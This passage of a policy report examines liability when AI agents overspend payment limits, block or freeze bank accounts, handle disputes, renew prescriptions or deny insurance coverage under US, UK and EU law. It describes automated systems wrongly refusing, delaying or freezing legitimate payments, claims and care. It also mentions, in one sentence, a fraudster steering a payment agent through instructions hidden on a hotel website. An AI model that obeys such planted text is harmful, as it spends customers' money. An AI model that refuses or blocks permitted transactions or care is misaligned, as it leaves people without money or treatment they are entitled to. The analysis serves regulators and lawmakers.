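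### A $200 limit and a $900 bill

Supervision helps prevent wrong payments but doesn't determine who bears the loss when one occurs. This question is arising more often as customers let agents pay for things. The FCA's *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* (2026) reports that one in five UK adults is open to letting AI make decisions for them. It also reports that Alipay's system for agents in China handled 120 million transactions in one week in February 2026.

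Suppose a customer tells an AI agent to spend no more than $200 in total on a hotel. The agent treats $200 as the limit per night and books five nights at $180, for a total of $900. The booking is nonrefundable and the customer doesn't use it. In the United States, who bears the loss depends on how the customer paid.

#### Debit cards and consumer bank transfers

Regulation E covers electronic payments from consumers' bank accounts. It protects customers from "unauthorized" transfers, which a person other than the customer starts without actual authority and which give the customer no benefit. If a thief uses a stolen debit card, the customer's liability is normally limited to $50 if the customer tells the bank within two business days of learning of the theft.

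The protection doesn't cover transfers made by someone who got the card or another means of access from the customer. The official commentary on Regulation E gives the example of a family member or co-worker who exceeds the authority they were given. The customer is fully liable for the transfers unless the customer has told the bank that this person is no longer authorised.

If the same rule covers the hotel booking, the customer bears the whole $900. The customer would then be better protected against a thief than against an agent that misunderstood a limit. The rule exists because the bank can't know what a customer privately told a relative. That reason is weaker when the limit is stored in software the bank could check.

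The exception for telling the bank matters for agents that run for weeks. Switching off an agent in its own app may not end its access to the account, so the customer should also tell the bank to stop accepting its payments. Telling the bank prevents further losses but doesn't recover the $900.

#### Credit cards

Regulation Z caps a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use of a credit card at $50. Use is unauthorised only if the person using the card had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder got no benefit. Apparent authority depends on what others could reasonably believe from the cardholder's conduct. The hotel saw valid card details and a completed booking but did not see the $200 limit.

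The Alabama case *Martin v. American Express* (1978) had nearly the same facts, but with a human agent. A cardholder lent a card to a business associate and, by the cardholder's account, set a $500 limit. The bill came to about $5,300. The court held that a cardholder who voluntarily lets another person use a card has authorised the use, even if that person ignores the spending limit. On that reasoning, the hotel customer would owe $900.

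The customer could also dispute the bill. Regulation Z lets cardholders challenge charges for goods or services that they didn't accept or that weren't delivered as agreed, and they don't have to pay the disputed amount while the card issuer investigates. This would help if the hotel had promised a room and provided none, but it is less likely to help if the hotel held the exact room the agent booked.

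#### Business transfers

Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which US states have adopted, governs most business wire transfers. Suppose a company tells its agent to pay a supplier up to $200 and the agent sends $900. The company and its bank have usually agreed on a security procedure, such as a password and a code. If the procedure is commercially reasonable and the bank follows it in good faith, the payment generally counts as the company's own, even if nobody authorised it.

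The company can still avoid bearing the loss if it proves that the order didn't come from anyone it had entrusted with payments or anyone who got access through the company. That will be difficult here, because the company gave the agent access.

Article 4A gives companies more protection if they plan ahead. A company can instruct its bank in writing not to accept payments above $200 from the agent. If the bank has agreed to follow the instruction and has had a reasonable chance to act on it, a $900 payment that violates it normally doesn't bind the company. The company and the bank can also agree on a procedure for catching mistaken amounts. If the company followed the procedure but the bank didn't, and the bank would have caught the error by following it, the company owes only the intended $200. The bank can then try to recover the other $700 from the supplier.

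Who pays for a mistake largely depends on the contract made before it, as in Quoine's dispute over cancelled trades. A small company should ask its bank about such limits before connecting an agent to its account.

### Does software count as a "person"?

Regulations E and Z both refer to use by a "person" other than the customer, and both define a person as a human being or an organisation. A language model is neither, so on this reading the customer made the hotel booking using a tool, as if they had typed the wrong amount into a banking app. The payment was therefore their own and can't be unauthorised. US contract law fits this view because it already attributes the acts of "electronic agents" to whoever uses them.

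The opposing argument is that the agent did more than a tool does. It chose the hotel, the dates and the price, and the customer never saw the total, so the choice shouldn't be treated as the customer's own act. A court wouldn't have to call the software a person to accept this. It could treat the company that runs the agent as the person who acted, since companies are persons under both regulations and this one sent the payment from its own computers.

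The customer may bear the loss from a wrong debit card payment whether or not the agent counts as a tool. If it does, the customer made the payment. If the agent's developer counts as the person who made the payment, the customer is liable even when the developer exceeds its authority, because the customer gave it access. The customer could argue that they gave access to only $200, but the commentary's rule on exceeding authority weighs against this.

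The answer matters more for a credit card. If the developer is a separate person, the court has to decide whether the developer had apparent authority to spend $900. The customer could win that argument if the hotel or the card issuer knew about the limit. If the agent is only a tool, the court doesn't need to consider apparent authority.

Looking to the company behind the agent seems the better reading when that company hosts the agent and controls its payments, but less suitable when customers run the software on their own computers. For debit payments, the cleaner solution would be to change the commentary so that customers aren't liable above a limit the bank could have checked.

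The tool argument helps customers in one way, because a bank would have to treat the agent's valid payment orders as the customer's own. The bank would then find it harder to justify blocking a rent payment simply because software sent it.

A fraudster may also take control of the agent, for instance by hiding instructions on a hotel's website. Regulation E treats a transfer as unauthorised if someone obtained the customer's card or login through fraud. But a fraudster who steers the agent needs neither, so it is less clear that the customer would be protected.

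### UK law asks about consent

Under the UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it in the form and by the procedure agreed with the bank. If a customer denies authorising a payment, the bank has to prove that it authenticated and recorded the payment correctly. Evidence that somebody used the customer's card or login isn't necessarily enough to prove that the customer authorised the payment.

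If the customer didn't consent to a payment, the bank must normally refund it by the end of the next business day. The customer may have to bear up to £35 of the loss, or all of it if they acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. A bank could argue that giving a password to an agent was grossly negligent, but this would be harder to argue if the bank itself had offered a way to connect the agent.

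If an agent with a £200 limit makes a £900 booking, whether the customer bears the payment depends on what the customer and the bank agreed. If the bank accepts the agent's confirmation as the customer's consent, the customer has probably authorised the payment. If the agreed form of consent includes the £200 limit, the payment falls outside it and the customer should get a refund. UK law may therefore be more generous to the customer than Regulation E, which leaves the customer liable when someone with access exceeds their authority.

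UK customers can sometimes also recover an authorised payment that the hotel itself took, if they hadn't agreed to the exact amount and it was more than they could reasonably have expected. They have eight weeks to ask for a refund, and the bank has ten business days to pay it or explain its refusal. But the bank may argue that the agent agreed to exactly £900 on the customer's behalf.

Mills concludes that the payments rulebook is designed for a human approver and isn't ready for agents. Current open banking consent relies on a person clicking "approve", which doesn't suit an agent acting over days or weeks. Banks also have no official register to check which company operates an agent or what the customer has let it do.

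### Mandates that record the customer's limit

Payment companies are trying to solve this with mandates, which are digital records of what a customer has allowed. In Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, the customer signs a mandate cryptographically so that others can detect any later change. For the hotel booking, the mandate could contain the destination, the dates and the $200 limit. The agent submits it with the booking, and the hotel or payment company can check that they match before taking the money.

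Visa and Mastercard are testing agent payments that replace the real card number with a token. The token can identify the agent and restrict its spending. Stripe and OpenAI have developed a similar system, the Agentic Commerce Protocol, in which the payment token can be limited to one seller and a maximum amount.

Recording a customer's $200 spending limit does not stop a hotel from charging $900, though it gives the customer evidence for a dispute. If the payment token is capped at $200, the charge fails and there is nothing to recover. The cap also has to apply to the total, because five charges of $180 would each pass a $200 limit.

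The table compares the likely outcomes if the customer or company didn't benefit from the payment.

| Payment | Only the agent knows the limit | The bank or seller could check the limit |
|---|---|---|
| US debit card or consumer transfer | Customer bears $900 | Customer may still bear $900 |
| US credit card | Customer probably bears $900 | Customer can argue for the $50 cap |
| US business transfer | Company probably bears $900 | Bank bears the excess if it ignored an agreed limit |
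| UK debit card or bank transfer | Depends on whether the agent gave consent in the agreed way | Customer should get a refund if the limit was part of the agreed consent |

Mandates can also hurt customers. Someone who hurriedly signs a limit of $2,000 instead of $200 has created good evidence against themselves. A strict limit can also cause a wrong hold. For example, if a local tax raises the price of a room from $195 to $205, an agent with a $200 limit may abandon the booking, when it would be better to ask the customer about the extra $5.

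The competing systems also don't work together, and Mills warns that each scheme's own rules could determine who is liable and how customers withdraw permission. A customer might cancel an agent's authority with one payment company but leave it active with another. The review recommends common standards for how agents prove their identity, what limits apply to their authority and how customers can revoke it, preferably within the UK's open finance programme for sharing financial data. However, the review notes that this programme may develop more slowly than the agents. The FCA has begun to act on the idea. PYMNTS's *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026) reports that the regulator plans a framework covering identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution.

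### Blocked payments and frozen accounts

Rules that make banks pay for fraud also give them a reason to stop legitimate payments. Since October 2024, UK banks have had to repay up to £85,000 to most victims of scams in which the customer sends the money. The sending and receiving banks split the cost equally, so letting through a £20,000 scam payment costs the sending bank about £10,000.

Delaying an honest payment costs the bank much less. It must cover any interest and charges the customer incurs because of the delay, and four days' interest on £20,000 at 4% is about £9. If the bank considered only these two sums, it would hold any payment with more than about a 1 in 1,100 chance of being a scam, and nearly all the customers it delayed would be honest.

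Under UK law, a bank can delay a payment only if it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud and needs time to investigate. It can delay the payment until the end of the fourth business day after receiving the order, but it must tell the customer about the delay by the end of the first, usually with its reasons. An unexplained score from an AI fraud-detection agent might not count as reasonable grounds.

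In the United States, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, the law behind Regulation E, makes a bank liable for losses it causes by failing to make a transfer that the customer properly ordered. There are exceptions, such as when the account holds too little money. The bank only has to follow the account's terms, which often allow it to stop suspicious payments. A customer whose rent payment was blocked could therefore claim the late fee in some cases, but would have to show that the block broke those terms.

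| Problem | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked or delayed payment | No general deadline to release it | Notice by the next business day; up to four business days' delay for suspected fraud |
| Frozen bank account | No general federal deadline for a fraud freeze | Bank must restore a blocked card or login once the reason has gone |
| Disputed debit payment | Decision in 10 business days, or up to 45 or 90 days with temporary credit | Refund by the next business day if unauthorised, unless the bank suspects the customer of fraud |

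A frozen account can do more harm than a blocked payment because it stops every transaction at once. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US consumer finance regulator, found that Wells Fargo had frozen more than a million accounts because of a faulty automated filter for suspicious deposits. Customers lost access to their money for an average of at least two weeks. The bank could have avoided this harm by, for example, holding only the suspicious deposit.

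A bank that suspects money laundering may be unable to tell a customer why it froze their account. In the United States it can't disclose that it has filed a suspicious activity report, and in the UK warning the customer can be a crime. UK banks may have to wait seven working days for the authorities to respond to a request to make a payment, and another 31 days if the authorities refuse. A court can extend the 31 days. An AI agent that freezes accounts too readily can leave an honest customer waiting for weeks without knowing why, so these freezes need a prompt check by someone who can see the full evidence.

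FINRA's Rule 2165 lets a broker hold payments and trades if it reasonably believes that someone is financially exploiting a client aged 65 or over, or an adult who can't protect their own interests. A hold can last 15 business days. The broker can add 10 if its internal review supports the suspicion, and 30 more if it has also reported the matter to a state authority or court. It must normally notify the client of the hold within two business days.

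The rule also requires the person who places, extends or ends the hold to work in a supervisory, compliance or legal role. An AI agent can therefore recommend such a hold but not impose it alone. Rules rarely require a human check on a refusal to pay, and the same check would make sense for long account freezes at banks.

### Refused disputes

Under Regulation E, customers have 60 days to dispute a payment after the bank sends the statement showing the error. The bank must investigate and decide within 10 business days. If it temporarily returns the money, it can take 45 days, or 90 days for debit card purchases, foreign payments and new accounts. For credit cards, the customer also has 60 days to write to the issuer, which must acknowledge the letter within 30 days and resolve the dispute within two billing cycles, or 90 days at most.

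An agent can help banks meet these deadlines, but a fast refusal may still be wrong. If the bank rejects a Regulation E dispute, it must explain its findings in writing and tell the customer that they can ask for the documents it relied on. If it takes back a temporary credit, it must notify the customer and continue to honour cheques and certain scheduled payments for five business days, which gives the customer some time to avoid missing a payment such as rent.

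In court, the bank has to prove that a disputed transfer was authorised. A customer may win three times their actual losses if the bank withheld the temporary credit and either didn't investigate in good faith or had no reasonable basis for its decision. An AI agent handling disputes may not meet that standard if it matches a login to the customer's phone and closes the case, because it hasn't checked whether another person or another agent used the phone.

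UK customers can complain about a payment to their bank, which normally has 15 business days to answer, or 35 in exceptional cases. They can then go to the Financial Ombudsman Service for free, normally within six months of the bank's final answer. This makes it practical to contest a refusal when the amount is too small to justify a lawsuit.

Bank of America ran prepaid debit cards for people receiving unemployment benefits. When fraud reports rose in 2020, the bank replaced reasonable investigations with a simple automated filter that rejected claims and froze accounts, according to the CFPB. People who reported stolen benefits could lose access to their remaining benefits. In 2022, the CFPB and another federal regulator fined the bank a total of $225 million and ordered it to compensate customers.

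## Medical rules: who is responsible for an AI's clinical or coverage decision

Under medical law, responsibility usually falls on a licensed clinician, rather than on a named manager as it can in banking. A clinician has to authorise a prescription drug before a patient gets it, and often has to agree before an insurer refuses treatment on medical grounds. AI agents can now take part in both decisions. In the United States, federal regulators, state boards and the courts split responsibility for overseeing them.

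### Devices and the practice of medicine

The federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software intended to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. The states decide who may practise medicine, and their boards license and discipline physicians. This division works well for a scanner and the doctor who reads the scan, but less well for an agent that renews prescriptions, because the agent is a company's product and also does a doctor's work.

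Doctronic, which runs Utah's first prescription pilot, considers its agent part of the practice of medicine, according to the Associated Press. Its executives wouldn't say whether they had asked the FDA for permission. Some experts think the agent falls under the FDA's authority because it directly affects care.

FDA clearance doesn't license software to prescribe, and software that a state allows to prescribe can still be a medical device. Federal drug law also requires a prescription to come from a "practitioner licensed by law". States decide whom to license, but no court has settled whether software can be a practitioner.

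### When decision-support software is exempt

Congress exempted some software for clinicians from device regulation in 2016. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance issued in January, explains the four criteria that the software must meet:

- It doesn't analyse medical images or signals such as heart tracings.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a treatment guideline.
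- It supports a health professional's decision or recommends options to them.
- It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

The last criterion matters because the clinician takes over part of the regulator's job. A doctor who can see the guideline and the laboratory result behind a suggestion may notice that one of them doesn't fit the patient. Software for time-critical decisions doesn't qualify, because the doctor is unlikely to have time to check it and the FDA expects automation bias to be worse in urgent situations.

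But clinicians who can review a recommendation may still miss its errors. In the dermatology experiment described earlier, physicians usually abandoned a correct answer when they thought a source supported the model's wrong one. The exemption depends on what the software is designed to let clinicians do, and developers don't have to measure how many errors clinicians catch.

A program that warns a doctor about a drug interaction can be exempt from the FDA's device rules. The FDA also won't enforce those rules against software that recommends a single antibiotic to a doctor, if that is the only appropriate choice and the software meets the other criteria. Software that makes recommendations to patients is a device, although the FDA has separate policies of not enforcing the rules against some low-risk products.

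An agent that sends a prescription renewal to the pharmacy by itself fails the third and fourth criteria, because it replaces the clinician's judgment and leaves no clinician to review its reasons. Nolla's acne agent in Utah probably fails the first as well, since the guidance treats any photograph analysed for a medical purpose as a medical image. The guidance isn't binding, but it gives developers little support for treating such agents as exempt.

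### What the FDA is considering for agents

The FDA has no rules specific to agents yet. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, to ask for ideas, not to set policy. The paper would rank functions by how independently they act and how much harm a wrong output could do. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, lists the paper's four levels of activity: giving information, directing someone to act, acting under a professional's supervision, and acting alone.

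An AI function that prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat on its own would rank below one that starts stroke treatment on its own, according to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). Developers couldn't lower a function's rank by adding "talk to your doctor" to an answer that tells the patient what to do.

The paper also proposes testing whether agents recognise tool errors and stop for a human check before irreversible actions. The tests would count needless escalation as a failure too, so an agent that sent every patient to the emergency department would score poorly. Few regulators have proposed measuring needless escalation this directly.

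The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get devices cleared, strongly favours this. Lenz notes that the FDA has been reluctant to make the same trade for other devices. This trade makes more sense when a clinician still reviews every order the agent makes. If an agent acts alone, monitoring may reveal a rare drug interaction only after it has harmed someone.

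Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA's discussion paper doesn't settle which functions count as devices, and that formal policy could be years away. The FDA also asked whether agents need extra oversight when they take several steps or use outside tools with fewer chances for human review, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The comment period closed on 19 October.

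UpDoc's software for managing type 2 diabetes medication, which the FDA cleared in December 2025, shows how an agent can fit the existing rules. McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* explains that patients report their data by voice or chat and receive new instructions under a treatment plan their provider has specified. Innolitics describes the software as a conversational interface to a fixed protocol. That design may be why an FDA spokesperson could still tell the Associated Press in July that the agency had authorised no AI chatbots.

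UpDoc's design also makes responsibility clearer. The clinician answers for the treatment plan, and the developer for software that fails to follow it.

### Who could license an AI to prescribe

The Healthy Technology Act, which Representative David Schweikert introduced in January 2025, would let AI qualify as a prescriber under federal law if a state authorised it and the FDA approved, cleared or authorised the product.

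The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which circulates model bills to state legislators, has drafted a *Clinical AI Services Act* that would instead have states license companies to run clinical AI, including AI that prescribes without a person reviewing each case. The bill would treat this work as a professional service rather than a federally regulated device. Each company would need a medical director and would start with a restricted licence.

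A licence that the state can revoke would give the company something to lose when its agent harms patients. But a state can't take a product out of the federal definition of a device by calling it a service. The draft also makes the rules hard to tighten, because a new rule that materially restricts what the AI may do would need two-thirds of a nine-member board, so four members could block it. The Associated Press reports that legislators in Iowa, Idaho and elsewhere have introduced their own licensing bills.

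The Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB), which represents the boards that license US physicians, has so far put responsibility on the physician. Under a policy that its member boards' delegates adopted (FSMB, 2024), a physician who follows an AI's recommendation should be able to give a reason, and one who departs from it should document why. Both requests are reasonable, but if only disagreement needs a written note, a busy physician has another reason to agree with the AI.

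The policy doesn't fit an agent that acts with no physician present. In May, the federation set up a group to draft recommendations or model guidelines for boards, with particular attention to such systems (FSMB, *Federation of State Medical Boards Announces New Workgroup*, 2026). In July, 11 organisations wrote to the federation, urging it to have boards oppose AI prescription renewals until their legality and safety have been reviewed (Public Citizen, 2026). The federation can only advise boards, because each state's law determines what its board can do.

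### Malpractice and product liability

A patient who sues for malpractice has to prove that the clinician owed them a duty of care, fell below the standard of care, and caused an injury by doing so. The standard is roughly what a competent clinician in the same field would have done in the circumstances. A physician who approves a dangerous dose can't escape liability just because an agent recommended it. Ignoring an agent's good advice is negligent only if a competent physician would have followed it.

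The standard can change as tools improve. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), Washington's Supreme Court held eye doctors liable for not giving a 32-year-old a simple glaucoma test, although the profession didn't routinely test people under 40. Few courts have gone that far. But if AI interaction checks become inexpensive and reliable, a patient could argue that a competent physician would have used one.

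Hospitals and clinics are usually liable for the negligence of the physicians they employ, and in many states they also have duties of their own. Pennsylvania's highest court held in *Thompson v. Nason Hospital* (1991) that a hospital must maintain safe equipment, select competent doctors, oversee care and enforce adequate policies. A court could apply the same duties to a hospital that buys an agent without testing it, or gives its physicians too many renewals to review properly.

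A developer may be liable for negligence or for a defective product. The product claim is less certain, because US courts have often hesitated to treat software as a product. Developers of medical products also have a defence, the learned intermediary rule, which usually lets them warn the physician instead of the patient. That defence is much weaker if the developer designed its agent to work without a physician.

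FDA review gives a developer only limited protection from lawsuits. The Supreme Court held in 2008 that the agency's most demanding form of approval blocks many state-law claims over a device's safety. But clearance based on similarity to an existing device, the route UpDoc took, generally doesn't block them.

Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) quotes Stanford professor Michelle Mello as saying that courts haven't decided whether the company behind an AI has the same responsibility as a doctor who signs a prescription, mostly because nobody has asked them to.

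### A missed drug interaction

Suppose a patient takes simvastatin for high cholesterol, and another doctor has just prescribed 12 weeks of itraconazole for a toenail infection. Doctors shouldn't combine the two, because itraconazole can raise simvastatin to levels that break down muscle and damage the kidneys. A clinic's AI agent renews the simvastatin even though it has a pharmacy record that lists both drugs. The patient ends up in hospital, with losses of $200,000.

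| Before the renewal went out | Physician | Clinic | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A physician saw both drugs and approved | Probably negligent, since simvastatin's label warns against the combination | Pays for an employed physician's negligence | May share liability for missing a known interaction |
| A physician approved from a summary that omitted itraconazole | Depends on whether a competent physician would have opened the record | May also be negligent for relying on that summary | More exposed, because the summary hid the danger |
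| No physician reviewed it | May be liable for writing or accepting unsafe rules | More exposed, because it chose to release renewals unreviewed | More exposed, because there was no physician to warn |

The pharmacist may also be liable for dispensing the drug despite an interaction alert.

Leaving the pharmacist out, suppose a jury awards $200,000 and puts 50% of the fault on the clinic ($100,000), 30% on the developer ($60,000) and 20% on the physician ($40,000). If the clinic employs the physician, it will usually have to cover the physician's share too. In states where each defendant owes only its own share, the patient would be $60,000 short if the developer were bankrupt. In other states, the patient could collect the full $200,000 from the clinic.

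The agent should have held this renewal and contacted a clinician, who might have paused the simvastatin until the patient finished the itraconazole. But suppose the patient had finished the itraconazole a year earlier, and the agent refused the renewal because it misread the date. The patient goes without simvastatin for months and has a heart attack.

That patient would have a much weaker case. If simvastatin cuts the risk of a heart attack by a quarter, three out of four patients who have a heart attack without the drug would have had one even with it. Courts traditionally require proof that the error more likely than not caused the injury, and a 25% chance falls short. Some states allow compensation for the lost chance of a better outcome, but elsewhere a clinic could wrongly refuse preventive drugs to thousands of patients and seldom have to pay for the resulting heart attacks.

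### The same software in the EU

In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that software that checks a patient's data for drug interactions and excessive doses is a medical device. EU law has no general exemption for software whose reasoning a doctor can review, so an interaction checker that is exempt in the United States can need certification in Europe. An outside body usually has to assess software that informs treatment decisions, and the requirements get stricter with the harm that a wrong decision could cause. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening this classification.

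EU member states mostly set their own rules on clinical responsibility, as US states do. EU rules on recognising prescriptions across borders define a prescription as one issued by a member of a regulated health profession who is entitled to issue it. Certifying the agent as a medical device would therefore not make it a prescriber in the EU either.

German law can make the patient's claim easier to prove. It presumes that the provider made an error if the harm came from a risk the provider could fully control, such as faulty equipment. It isn't clear whether an agent's missed drug interaction counts as such a risk, because a clinic can't fully control what a language model produces. If it doesn't, the patient may still have a claim against the developer under the EU's new Product Liability Directive.

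### Coverage decisions: a clinician for the refusal

The FDA's device rules usually don't cover the software insurers use to approve and deny claims, because US law exempts administrative software. Insurance law does more to protect patients from this software.

Medicare, the federal insurance programme for people over 65 and some disabled people, lets members choose private plans called Medicare Advantage. Before such a plan refuses care as medically unnecessary, a physician or another professional with suitable expertise must review the decision. The plan must consider the patient's history, their doctor's recommendations and the clinical notes. In 2024 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) explained that plans may use algorithms to help make coverage decisions, but may not end rehabilitation based only on a predicted length of stay. The suit against UnitedHealth accuses the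 company of much the same practice.

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, is stricter about the software. An AI tool may not "deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another competent licensed professional may make that decision, after considering the individual patient. The ban on delay also covers an agent that leaves a request unanswered. But federal law largely keeps the state from applying SB 1120 to Medicare Advantage plans and to employers that pay their workers' claims themselves.

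Other states have followed. Washington's SB 5395 prohibits using AI as the sole basis for a denial, and Texas, Arizona and Maryland have similar laws, according to Artificer Health's blog post *The Federal AI Prior Authorization Paradox*. Texas prohibits software from making an adverse decision even in part, while Arizona requires the insurer's medical director to review each denial individually and use independent judgment.

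None of these laws requires a clinician to review an approval. An approval by software upholds the treating doctor's judgment that the patient needs the treatment, but a refusal overrules that judgment without another clinician having considered the case. A wrong refusal also harms mainly the patient, whereas the insurer can audit wrong approvals later.

Checking only refusals also takes much less time. If an insurer receives 1,000 requests and the software proposes refusing 80, a 10-minute review of each refusal takes about 13 hours. Reviewing all 1,000 would take about 167 hours and delay care for the 920 patients whose requests the software would have approved.

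For prescriptions, the law puts the check on the opposite decision.

| Decision | Clinician needed to go ahead? | Clinician needed to refuse? |
|---|---|---|
| Renewing a prescription | Yes, unless a state has changed its rules | No general rule |
| Medicare Advantage coverage | Not at the insurer | Yes, if the reason is medical |
| Coverage under SB 1120 | Not at the insurer | Yes, if the reason is medical |

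Requiring a clinician to release a drug makes sense because the drug can injure the patient. Wrongly refusing a drug can also injure the patient, and prescribing law does little to prevent that. States that allow AI agents to renew prescriptions should adopt the insurance rule and require a clinician to review each refusal before the patient's supply runs out.

The insurance rules still depend on clinicians doing a real review, and the patients suing Cigna say that didn't happen. Georgetown CHIR's *CMS's WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* reports that patient groups accuse some Medicare Advantage plans of letting AI decide alone. Becker's *31 House Democrats press CMS on Medicare prior authorization pilot* cites a 2018 government report which found that plans' denials were overturned in 75% of appeals, but that patients and providers appealed only about 1% of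 denials. Appeals therefore can't make up for a careless first review.

### Medicare's own pilot

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, rarely required approval in advance until January 2026, when CMS began a pilot called WISeR in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The pilot covers services that CMS considers prone to waste or fraud, such as steroid injections for back pain. According to AAMC's *CMMI Releases New Prior Authorization Model for Medicare*, providers can choose whether to request approval first, but if they don't, a reviewer checks the claim before Medicare pays.

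Six technology companies handle the requests, and CMS encourages them to use AI. A human clinician must review every denial. But the companies earn a share of the spending they prevent, as Hanson explains in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*. They lose the payment for a case if the patient wins an appeal, and poor quality scores reduce their pay.

The appeal penalty is weak if few patients appeal. Suppose a company earns $200 for each injection it refuses, and it refuses 100, of which 20 were medically necessary. If one of those 20 patients appeals and wins, the company loses $200 and keeps $19,800, including $3,800 from the other 19 wrong refusals. The company also employs the clinician who reviews the refusals.

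There were also long delays in the first months. In February, CMS told the New Jersey contractor, Genzeon, that 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, some for as long as 23 days, although the company had agreed to decide within three. The Arizona contractor, Zyter, had sent no decision letters. Genzeon said it had fixed most of the causes, and Zyter said the problems were technical and didn't affect clinical review. But a missing approval letter may delay a patient's care as long as a refusal would.

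In Ohio, by contrast, the errors were probably mistaken approvals. Innovaccer's system wasn't ready, so the company said it would approve every request until it was, according to records that EFF obtained. Some of those approvals may have wasted public money, but patients didn't have to wait for the software to work. Approving every request is a sensible default when a coverage system fails, but it would be dangerous for an agent that prescribes drugs.

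Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026) describes a study that compared the six pilot states with the rest of the country. In the first six months, patients in those states received 15% fewer steroid injections than expected and nearly 20% fewer of the other services studied. The researchers can't yet tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary.

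The gap narrowed after the first three months, which is consistent with some patients receiving their treatment late. Hanson cites an April survey of 16 Washington hospitals in which approval alone took four to eight weeks for procedures that patients used to get within about two weeks. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) also describes reports of patient harm in the documents EFF obtained. To find out how much harm the pilot did, CMS would have to follow patients whose requests the companies refused or delayed, including those who never appealed.

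The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found in May that CMS should have sent Congress the document launching the pilot before the document took effect. The Senate voted 50–46 in July against taking up a repeal. The pilot is due to run until the end of 2031, but Congress could cut off its funding in the next spending bill. If it continues, CMS should pay the companies for accurate and timely decisions, so that they no longer earn more by refusing care.
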